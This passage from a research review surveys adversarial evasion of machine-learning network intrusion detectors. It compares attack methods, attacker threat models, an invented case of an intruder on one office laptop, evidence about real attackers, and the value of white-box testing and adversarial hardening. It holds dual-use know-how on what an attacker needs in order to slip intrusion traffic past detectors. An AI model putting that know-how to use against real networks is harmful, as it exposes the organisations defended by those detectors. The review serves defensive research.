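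One version of the attack saw all 30 packets before choosing any changes. It succeeded 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another. A second version saw only past packets and had to commit to each change before the next packet arrived, as it would on a live connection. Its success rates were 33.2% and 5.6%.

These figures do not apply directly to intrusion detection. NetGuise needs cooperating computers on both sides of the censor and has to imitate one chosen application, whereas an intruder's traffic only has to be labeled "benign". But such a large drop gives reason to doubt results from recorded traffic when the attack depends on unpredictable replies. The problem is smaller for a scan or a flood, because the attacker can largely plan the packets in advance. Tan and colleagues had earlier tried to deal with unpredictable replies in an attack that used a Kalman filter to predict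 the flow's features.

Researchers can also add evasion to a working tool. *DeepRed* did this with a control channel and tested it on detectors that used different features, training data and processing steps. The packet-level changes kept the channel working and reduced detection rates by up to 20%, much less than the best results above. This shows that an attack that must keep its channel working will not always reach a high evasion rate. Because the detectors and attacks differ, the gap does not measure how much evasion is lost by keeping an attack functional.

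### Which objections remain

The table compares the five methods with the most detailed results. All of them recompute the classifier's input from the altered packets.

| Method | Whose packets change | Test of the attack's effect | Knowledge and feedback | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search, by Han and colleagues | The attacker's | Replay on small test networks | Benign traffic and none to all of the features; no feedback | 33% to 99% of detected packets (Kitsune) |
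| PANTS, by Jin and Apostolaki | Those of the endpoints or of a device on the path, as the operator specifies | None; rules limit the changes | Full access to the model | Median of 35% |
| NetMasquerade, by Liu and colleagues | The attacker's | Sending rate of floods only | Public benign traffic; blocking reveals verdicts | 75% to nearly 100% of flows |
| Phantom state, by Ennaji and colleagues | The attacker's, in timing only | None | Approximate window settings; no feedback | 0% to 96% of detected windows |
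| NetGuise, by Wu and colleagues | Both directions | Not an intrusion | Surrogate classifiers; no feedback | 82% with later packets known, 33% without (first dataset) |

The evasion rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Rates per packet or per window also overstate an intrusion's chance of escaping notice, because all of its packets or windows have to evade detection.

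These attacks largely answer the objection that evasive feature vectors correspond to no real traffic. Controlling only one side of the conversation is not a decisive obstacle either, at least for scans, floods and other attacks that depend little on the server's exact replies. The extractor remains a partial obstacle. Han and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed without knowing the exact features, but at a lower rate. None of these methods has been tested against a commercial flow meter whose settings are unknown.

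The evidence is weaker on whether an altered attack still works. Han and colleagues replayed altered attacks against a target, and *DeepRed* used a functioning channel. The other studies mostly infer that the attack still works from unchanged payloads or limits on delay.

The attacks differ most in the feedback they need from the detector. PANTS assumes access to the model, and NetMasquerade assumes that the attacker can infer the detector's verdicts from whether traffic is blocked. Methods that use no feedback, including those of Han and of Ennaji, can still succeed, but their results vary widely from one kind of attack to another. An attacker who cannot see the verdicts would therefore not know how well such a method was likely to work.

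None of these teams reports an attack on a deployed commercial intrusion detector. Liu and colleagues state that they attacked no real detection system, and the others used research detectors or classifiers trained for their experiments. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* describes a test that came closer. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a published design to build a model that detects malware's control traffic. They trained it on data similar to the production model's, and it performed about as well as that model. They then crafted altered samples and queried the model directly, which an outsider facing the deployed product might not be able to do.

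## Threat models proposed for intrusion research, and the case for testing unrealistic attacks

Published attacks on intrusion detectors assume attackers with very different knowledge and access. PANTS requires full access to the detector's model, NetMasquerade requires the attacker to see which probes get through, and the phantom-state attack requires only rough knowledge of the detector's time windows. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" miss much of this variety because they mainly describe what the attacker knows about the model. Several researchers have therefore proposed more detailed threat models for intrusion detection.

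### Five elements of an attacker's power

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker by five elements of the target system that the attacker might know or control. They assume the attacker has already compromised at least one machine inside the network and wants to keep and extend that access without being noticed.

| Element | What the attacker may have | What is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read access, write access or neither | Usually neither |
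| Feature set | Full, partial or no knowledge | Partial knowledge, from expertise |
| Detection model | Full, partial or no knowledge | Usually none |
| Oracle | Unlimited, limited or no feedback | Usually none; some if the system blocks traffic; unlimited on a purchased copy |
| Manipulation depth | Changes to packets or to the feature vector | Changes to packets |

Power over one element does not guarantee power over another. An attacker who steals the training data may get only packet captures, without the features, if the organisation computes those just before training. An attacker who can add traffic to the training data may also know nothing about the features.

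The most realistic attacker in the researchers' ranking changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no access to the training data and no feedback. They think someone of average skill could do this at low cost. An attacker who buys a copy of the target's commercial detector comes next. They call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the features, or access to the model or training data of a detector the organisation built itself, because the attacker would first have to break into the systems that store them. The lowest-ranked attacks are those that need control of a commercial supplier's model or training data, and those that work only on feature vectors. The researchers based the ranking on how organisations usually deploy detectors, not on a count of real intrusions.

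The researchers then applied the model to the literature up to March 2021. Their survey table has 38 entries, some of them for different attack scenarios in the same paper, and only five describe attacks on packets. Two of these five used datasets made for recognising Tor and VPN traffic. The other three, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, Wu and co-authors, and Han and colleagues, attacked intrusion detectors. Many of the other papers checked that their altered samples kept their integrity and malicious logic, but a feature-space study can check this only on the numbers in a record.

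The model also separates the size of an attack's effect from its feasibility. A 2018 poisoning attack by Pan Li and co-authors cut detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but the attacker had to know every feature and be able to read and add to the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic. They consider Aiken and Scott-Hayward's attack very realistic, although the detector still caught 70% of the altered traffic.

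### Which conditions an attacker needs together

In their 2026 review, elShehaby and Matrawy use an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the conditions for reaching it. Unlike a list, the tree shows which elements an attacker has to combine. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node.

To evade the detector, an attacker must change either the feature vector or the packets. Changing the vector requires access to it, up-to-date knowledge of the model, and identifying which features can be changed. To change the packets, the attacker needs access to them and must keep both the connection and the attack working. The attacker must also handle side-effect features and work out which packets would produce the desired vector, which also requires knowing the features and the model. Packets are easier to access than feature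 vectors, but changing them in a way that evades the detector requires meeting more conditions.

The tree contains no probabilities, but invented ones show how its nodes work. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of keeping the connection working, a 70% chance of keeping the attack working and a 50% chance of choosing useful features. If these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all three conditions is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. Suppose the attacker can also learn about the model from an insider, with a 1% chance of success, or from side channels, with a 20% chance. The attacker will choose the side channels, so ruling out insiders helps the defender very little.

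elShehaby and Matrawy mark three routes as partly feasible: blind changes to packets, side channels, and a surrogate trained with current information about the target's training data. They see a catch in each. They also set a stricter standard than Apruzzese and colleagues. A practical attack, in their view, must be black-box, and an attacker who knows the target's feature set and extractor in detail no longer qualifies. Both teams accept that an attacker might guess some features.

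The tree is a poorer fit for attacks that imitate benign traffic. Han and colleagues' search method used no knowledge of the model and still had some success against Kitsune when the attacker knew none of Kitsune's features. Up-to-date knowledge of the model makes an attack more reliable but does not seem strictly necessary.

### Valid traffic and coherent attacks

*SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) reviews 98 publications and proposes two tests for the altered traffic itself. The traffic is valid if it obeys the constraints of network traffic in general, and coherent if it also obeys those of its type of attack.

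They illustrate the difference with Slowloris, a denial-of-service attack that holds many connections to a web server open for as long as possible. In their example, the attacker's packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection idle for 30 seconds. An evasion method might produce three altered versions.

| Shortest gap (seconds) | Longest gap (seconds) | Valid? | Coherent? |
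|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 32 | Yes | No, the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives |
| 26 | 24 | No, the shortest gap exceeds the longest | No |

A classifier might label all three benign, but only the first would be a working attack. Vitorino and colleagues also listed 26 evasion methods that researchers had used on intrusion detectors and judged that only five could respect such constraints. Two of the five, JSMA and the One Pixel attack, came from image recognition and qualified only because they change few features. Vitorino and colleagues expected both to produce mostly harmless or impossible flows. JSMA produced many invalid records in Merzouk and colleagues' experiment, which supports that expectation.

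Coherence is useful because it focuses on what the traffic does, but it can be too narrow. Vitorino and colleagues define it by the characteristics that distinguish one class of attack from the others, but an attacker does not need to stay within one class. Someone who wants to disable a web server can switch from Slowloris to a different slow attack, and Verkerken and colleagues' variants of password guessing show how much freedom an attacker can gain by changing methods. A test of coherence might reject such an attack even though it achieves the attacker's goal.

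### An attacker on one office laptop

In an invented case, an employee of an accounting firm opens an infected attachment, which gives an attacker control of one office laptop. The attacker wants to find the firm's file server, guess its password and send the files to a machine outside the firm's network. The firm has bought a flow-based detector that sends alerts to an administrator but blocks nothing.

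The attacker has no access to the model or to the training data, which the supplier keeps on its own network. The attacker can guess part of the feature set, since almost any flow-based detector is likely to use durations, byte counts and packet counts. The attacker has no oracle, because nothing visible happens when the detector raises an alert. The attacker can change every packet the laptop sends, but does not control the file server's replies. The attacker controls both ends of the connection only when the files leave the network.

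The attacker therefore cannot use PANTS, which needs access to the model, or NetMasquerade, which needs feedback. The attacker could try a search like that of Han and colleagues, using the employee's own traffic as the benign sample. This traffic is easy to record locally, but it reflects one person's use of the network and may differ from what the detector learned as normal for the whole firm. The attacker would also have to send the altered traffic without knowing whether it evades the detector.

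Small changes to the scenario alter these conclusions. If the firm configured the detector to block flagged traffic, the attacker could test disguises on connections to an outside machine, at some risk of discovery. If the infected laptop belonged to the detector's administrator, the attacker might be able to read the alerts.

The five elements leave out the other defences on the network. The file server may record every failed login, whatever the flows look like. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points out that some intrusion detectors divert traffic that matches a known signature before it reaches any machine-learning model, so a disguise aimed at the model would achieve nothing. The attacker might also find the server's password saved on the laptop and log in as the employee without guessing any passwords.

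### What real attackers have been seen to do

The 2022 paper argues that attackers usually prefer such simple methods to the algorithms that researchers study. Its evidence comes mainly from other areas of security. At Facebook, for example, the software that examines a post's content is the last of four layers of spam defence. The earlier layers check for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A blocked spammer normally cannot tell which layer stopped them.

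The researchers also searched for evidence of adversarial attacks in the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined web pages that a security company's commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. In July 2022, there were 9,174 such pages imitating the 40 most frequently targeted websites. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these by eye, until they had found 100 that could plausibly be deliberate evasion.

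The methods on those 100 pages were simple. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped images, with some pages using several methods. None of these changes requires a gradient. However, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain the attackers didn't use one, because they cannot tell from a changed image how it was made.

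The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would exclude any highly successful evasion, which would make the detector confident that the page was harmless. A person looking at screenshots might also miss small calculated changes to pixels. The sample is better evidence that simple methods are common than that sophisticated ones are absent, and it concerns images of web pages, not network flows.

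A phishing competition in 2021 shows how much effort evasion can take. Contestants had to modify ten phishing pages, without changing their appearance, so that seven detectors gave them low scores. They could see the scores and submit as many pages as they liked. Four teams succeeded in all 70 cases, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries but finished on the 42nd and last day, and their strategy included waiting to see how others did. The person in third place needed 608 queries and finished by day 12. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which does not account for this time and expertise.

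In a discussion that the paper quotes, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without obvious shared features. Berlin also asked why a company should give this threat priority when many attacks that are more common already get past its defences.

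Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used image data and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five of the 88 papers included experiments on a real machine-learning system.

The lack of documented cases against network detectors is weak evidence that none have occurred. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, which analyses 32 AI security incidents, notes that real-world reports are few and omit crucial information about the company and the AI application. An evaded detector also raises no alert, so its owner may never learn of the evasion. Even if investigators find the intrusion by other means, they may not be able to tell whether a delay between packets was deliberate.

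A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that an attack has not happened if few such attacks are reported. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder has used gradients to evade a deployed network detector, and that a public report would reveal such a case only 5% of the time. After finding no report, they should lower their estimate only to (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80), or about 19%. If reports revealed 90% of such cases, the estimate would fall to about 2%.

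Attackers who never compute gradients might still find the same weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to select promising changes to a file and then tries many of them. The paper suggests that a real attacker could instead make more attempts, choosing changes at random and keeping the best. On a network, however, this attacker would need feedback that intrusion detectors rarely give.

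### Reasons to test attacks that nobody is likely to use

There is still a strong case for testing unrealistic attacks. Many security researchers hold that a system should remain safe even if attackers learn how it works. A detector that depends on keeping its feature list or model secret loses that protection permanently if an employee sells the details or an intruder copies them. In other fields, models are often poorly protected. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which 41% of mobile apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all.

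Many organisations use the same commercial detector. Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) rank control over a supplier's training data among the least realistic attacker powers, but they warn that an attacker who gained it could potentially attack every customer. A rare event with such wide consequences may deserve more testing than its probability alone suggests.

Sophisticated evasion could also come to take less work. Suppose a successful intrusion is worth 100 days of work to an attacker. Guesswork takes one day and succeeds 60% of the time, while a specially built evasion tool takes 30 days and succeeds 80% of the time. Against a single target, guesswork has an expected net value of 60 − 1 = 59 days, compared with 80 − 30 = 50 for the tool. But if the tool works unchanged on ten targets, it takes only three days per target, and its net value per target rises to 80 − 3 = 77. If AI programming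 tools reduced the work of building it from 30 days to five, it would be the better choice even against one target, with a net value of 80 − 5 = 75. Evidence from 2022 that attackers preferred simple methods may therefore not hold once evasion tools take less work per target.

### When a white-box test covers weaker attackers

Researchers also defend white-box tests as a worst case. Raj and colleagues describe such a test as an upper bound on vulnerability and write that a model that withstands it will necessarily resist weaker black-box attacks. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call white-box access to a deployed detector highly unrealistic, but argue that a detector that holds up under such harsh assumptions will be even more useful under realistic ones.

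The argument is sound if the test meets two conditions. Let R be the set of feature vectors that a real attacker's changes to packets could produce, F the set that the test allows, and s(x) the detector's malicious score for a vector x. Then

if R ⊆ F, the lowest score in R ≥ the lowest score in F

If F contains every vector in R and even the lowest score in F triggers an alert, then every vector in R triggers one too. The search must also find that lowest score, or prove that no score in F falls below the threshold. Knowing the model's weights does not by itself satisfy either condition.

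Tests that allow only small changes often fail the first condition. A hypothetical detector might flag a certain kind of flow only if it lasts less than 60 seconds. If a test can change the duration by at most two seconds, it cannot get the 2.10-second example flow past this detector, so the detector looks perfectly robust. Yet a client that pauses for 70 seconds evades it without knowing anything about the model.

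Raj and colleagues allowed changes of at most a tenth of a standard deviation per feature. An attacker who pads packets or waits between requests can easily exceed that. But their test also gave the attacker too much freedom, because it could change every feature independently, and they acknowledge that some of the resulting vectors may match no real flow. A test like this can overstate a detector's weakness to small changes and understate its weakness to large ones. They attacked their random forest with changes computed on a neural network, so that result is not a white-box result.

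The second condition has caused problems in image recognition, where some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied this problem in nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them with attacks designed for the purpose.

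The same doubt applies to some results on intrusion detectors. For their "no-defense defense", elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The networks had one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features, and one of three activation functions, which determine how each artificial neuron responds to its input. Shallow networks with fewer features and the ReLU activation function were generally the hardest to fool, and a simple network of this kind outperformed deeper networks that had been adversarially trained.

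All the attacks in that study, FGSM, PGD and BIM, follow gradients. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for any negative input, so its gradient there is also zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Part of the improvement could therefore come from making the search harder rather than making the detector safer. Testing attacks that don't use gradients would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also chose features by how well they separate the classes, not by how hard they are for an attacker to change. With only 12 features, the detectors' F1 scores on unaltered traffic were between 0.960 and 0.978, compared with at least 0.995 with 30 or more.

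Zaro's exact search on tree-based detectors meets the second condition, but its guarantee covers only changes within the chosen limits. To meet both conditions, a test would have to include large delays, extra packets, split flows and changes in the server's replies. Without them, a low success rate shows only that one search found few evasive vectors within a limited range.

### Whether training on unrealistic attacks helps

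Unrealistic attacks may also be useful as training examples. Adversarial training and its variants, together known as adversarial hardening, need many altered examples, and realistic ones can be slow to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues report that producing one realistic malware example took an average of 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one made with PGD.

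The researchers tested in three domains whether unrealistic examples that are easy to generate could protect a model against realistic attacks. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, while the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attack, PGD, edited the features directly, while the realistic attack, AIMED, changed the program file and ran it to check that it still worked.

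For botnet traffic, PGD was again the unrealistic attack. The realistic one, FENCE, also follows gradients, but it groups related features, and when it changes one feature it recalculates the others in that group. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the researchers' validity rules, and none of PGD's did. The table shows what share of the realistic attack's examples each model still classified correctly.

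| Domain and dataset | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, news | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

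Unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Using more of them did not help. Even with four times as many misspelled sentences, the text models were protected much less than they were with synonyms, and raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no noticeable difference.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of attack change an example. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If one attack changes two features by (3, 4) and another by (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For botnet traffic, the average similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the dataset. For malware, the similarity between the unrealistic attacks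 and AIMED was only 0.39.

They also compared how far each attack moved an example, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class it imitated. On average, AIMED moved malware about 42 times that distance, while PGD moved it 0.02 times. The two botnet attacks, PGD and FENCE, were much closer in size. On the dataset where the researchers examined individual features, both attacks most changed the count of bytes sent from port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Training on PGD examples had therefore exposed the botnet detectors to roughly the changes that FENCE would make.

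The botnet result is encouraging, but FENCE is a feature-space attack. Its designers meant its vectors to be convertible into traffic, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accepted this without sending any packets. They knew of no usable packet-level attack on botnet detectors. Padding, long delays or a new way of running the control channel might move the features in directions that neither PGD nor FENCE explored, as AIMED did with malware.

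The 100% figures should also be read with caution. The paper's text gives slightly lower values for the first botnet dataset, an improvement of about 96 percentage points with PGD. More importantly, a detector that labelled everything as botnet traffic would score 100% on this measure. The researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random malicious example a higher score than a random benign one. On Rbot, the AUC was only 63.5% both before and after hardening with PGD, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold, so it cannot show how many false alarms the hardened detectors would raise.

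Vitorino and colleagues warn that unrealistic training examples can teach a model distorted characteristics and harm its performance on ordinary traffic. In the botnet results for Virut, however, realistic examples did more harm. Training with PGD, which produces unrealistic examples, lowered the AUC from 80.0% to 78.8%, while training with FENCE, which produces realistic ones, lowered it to 71.9%. Whether unrealistic examples help seems to depend less on their validity than on whether they resemble the changes that attackers will make. To check that resemblance, a defender has to produce at least some realistic attacks.

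### What different claims require

Many disputes about realism arise because papers test a model and then draw conclusions about attackers. Three kinds of claim each need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the paper should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model sensitivity: small changes to the input alter the detector's output | A feature-space test | Which features changed and by how much, the scaling, the rules enforced, the strength of the search, and the false alarm rate |
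| Feasible evasion: an attacker could send traffic that evades the detector and still does its work | Altered packets, processed by the detector's own extractor and sent to a live target | The attacker's position and power over each of the five elements, the extractor's settings, and the share of attempts that both evade detection and succeed |
| Operational risk: organisations should expect harm from such attacks | Tests on deployed systems and evidence about attackers | The cost to the attacker, simpler alternatives, the other defences in place, and the likely loss |

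A paper can claim that a model is sensitive to altered features without assuming a realistic attacker. Zaro can report how far these changes lowered a neural network's detection rate without showing that anyone could send the corresponding packets. Such a result can help a designer compare models. If the paper also says that the model is robust, it should state whether the search was exhaustive and which real changes the search did not cover.

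A paper that claims an evasion attack is feasible should describe the attacker in more detail than "black-box". It could say, for example, that the attacker controls one laptop, knows none of the detector's features, has recorded a week of benign traffic from that laptop and receives no feedback. Readers can then judge whether these assumptions fit their own network. The paper should also report failed attempts, since an attacker without feedback cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail.

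A claim about operational risk requires a comparison with what attackers can already do. Suppose an organisation faces 20 intrusion attempts a year, its other defences miss 10% of the intrusions that its network detector misses, and each successful intrusion costs $500,000. If 5% of ordinary attempts get past the detector and still work, the expected annual loss is 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $50,000. If disguising the attempts raises that share to 30%, the expected loss rises to $300,000. The disguise accounts for the additional $250,000, minus any extra loss the same attackers could have caused with a simpler method, such as a stolen password.
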